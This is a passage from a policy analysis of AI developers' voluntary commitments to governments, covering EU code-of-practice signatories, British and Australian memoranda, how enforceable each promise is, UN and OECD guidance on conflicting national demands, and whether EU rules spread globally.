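|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

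The European Commission promises developers that sign the EU's code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Google signed but complained that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe, which suggests that it saw the code as the best available option but not a good one.

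xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach. Its signature on the safety chapter did nothing to prevent the Grok scandal five months later. That chapter concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so this doesn't prove that the chapter is useless, but a signature says little about how carefully a company treats other risks.

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and according to Kroet (2025), it also claimed that the code restricts innovation. But Meta joined Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in signing a separate European code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. Marking images was also the promise to the White House that companies kept best in 2024, and it doesn't require them to delay a model. Signing the safety chapter of the code Meta rejected commits companies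 to more, including assessments that could show a model isn't ready.

The Chinese developers' reasons are less clear. They may see little benefit in a closer relationship with European regulators, or may earn too little in Europe to bother.

### Agreements with Britain and Australia

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed memoranda of understanding with the British government. OpenAI's, from July 2025, covers the use of AI in public services, investment in data centres and sharing more technical information with the AI Security Institute. By its own terms, it is voluntary and not legally binding. In a 2026 memorandum with Australia, Anthropic agreed to share what it learns about its models' abilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations. Courts normally can't enforce such memoranda.

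These agreements can still be useful. The institute gets to examine models that it has no legal right to see, and developers get free advice from some of the best testers in the world, so both lose something if the relationship ends. But a developer in a hurry can accept that loss, as Britain found with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025. Google later told Time magazine that it had given the institute access only after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation and faced no penalty.

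Other promises that companies have made to host countries would be more costly to break:

| Promise | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|
| Memoranda with Britain and Australia | The government can complain, end the cooperation, or propose a law |
| OpenAI's promises to Canada | Ministers can carry out their threat to legislate |
| The EU's code of practice | The company loses its easiest way of showing compliance, and the Act still applies |
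| X's written commitment to Indonesia | Officials can block Grok again |
| DeepSeek's commitments to Italy's competition authority | A fine of up to €10 million |

The promises with the strongest backing aren't necessarily about the most serious risks. The Italian promise covers little more than warning labels, while the memoranda, which have weaker backing, cover dangerous capabilities. Governments negotiate memoranda partly to attract investment, which can make them reluctant to criticise the company afterwards.

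### When two countries demand opposite things

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, include advice for companies facing conflicting national demands. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law and respect human rights wherever they operate. If local law conflicts with those rights, they should "seek ways to honour" the rights as far as circumstances allow, and be able to show that they tried. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a legal matter, even in a country where no court would punish them.

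The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which about fifty governments have adopted, put more emphasis on obedience and make following domestic law a company's first obligation. When domestic law conflicts with the Guidelines, the company should follow the Guidelines as far as it can without breaking that law.

Suppose a host government orders a developer to hand over a dissident's conversations. Under either standard, the developer should check whether the order is lawful, challenge it if it can, and disclose as little as possible. It could also avoid storing such conversations in that country in the first place. If the government insists and the dissident might be tortured, Principle 23 points strongly towards refusing, even if the developer has to leave the market. A developer can therefore be right to resist a host government, and isn't necessarily accountable to the people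 who live there just because it obeys.

Neither standard settles a conflict between two governments that both have reasonable aims. If American law required a developer to cut off a hospital in Toronto and a Canadian contract required it to continue, the developer would probably obey whichever government could hurt it more, which is usually its home government.

Under the OECD Guidelines, each participating government runs a National Contact Point, where a person, union or charity with a legitimate interest can bring a complaint against a company. The contact point decides whether the complaint deserves attention, offers mediation, and publishes a statement at the end. It can make recommendations, but it can't fine the company, force it to take part or award compensation.

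Privacy International and other groups used this procedure in 2013 against Gamma International, a surveillance company based in Britain, after activists said Bahrain had used its software to spy on them. About two years later the British contact point criticised Gamma for having no human rights policy and recommended changes, which Gamma didn't have to make. The contact point couldn't confirm whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain.

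Kenya hasn't adopted the Guidelines, so a user in Nairobi with a complaint about an American developer would normally have to take it to the American contact point, which is part of the State Department. The procedure costs little and can produce a useful public record, but it works best against companies that care about their reputation.

### Do EU rules become global practice?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, popularised the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU standards, and it may apply them everywhere if making separate versions is expensive. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumer customers worldwide. Foreign legislatures may then copy the EU's rules.

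EU rules on testing and documentation are likely to spread beyond Europe much more than EU rules on outputs. Training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a rule about training or testing is likely to affect everyone who uses the model. A developer that runs a safety test for the EU also learns something about the model it sells in Indonesia. But developers can easily change what a finished model does in each country. X did this when it limited one of its image restrictions to places where the images were illegal, and Meta did something similar by excluding Europeans from a licence.

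CSIS found the same four basic duties in the EU's code and the American state bills, which gives some support to the claim that the American duties came from the EU. However, the EU was probably not the main source, since Anthropic's safety framework and the Seoul commitments both came more than a year before its code. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. The EU and the states seem largely to have turned industry practice into law, which is closer to a San Francisco effect.

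Other jurisdictions have been least likely to adopt the most far-reaching parts of the EU's regime. No American state has adopted the EU's lower computing threshold or its wider list of harms. South Korea's AI law shares some features with the EU's, including extra duties for high-impact systems, but its fines are far smaller.

The ban on nudification tools that took effect on 2 December should provide a better test, because it goes beyond what the industry was already doing. It prohibits AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Developers could respond by removing the ability from their models everywhere or by blocking only European users. Repeating the journalists' test of Grok with accounts in several countries would show which they had chosen.
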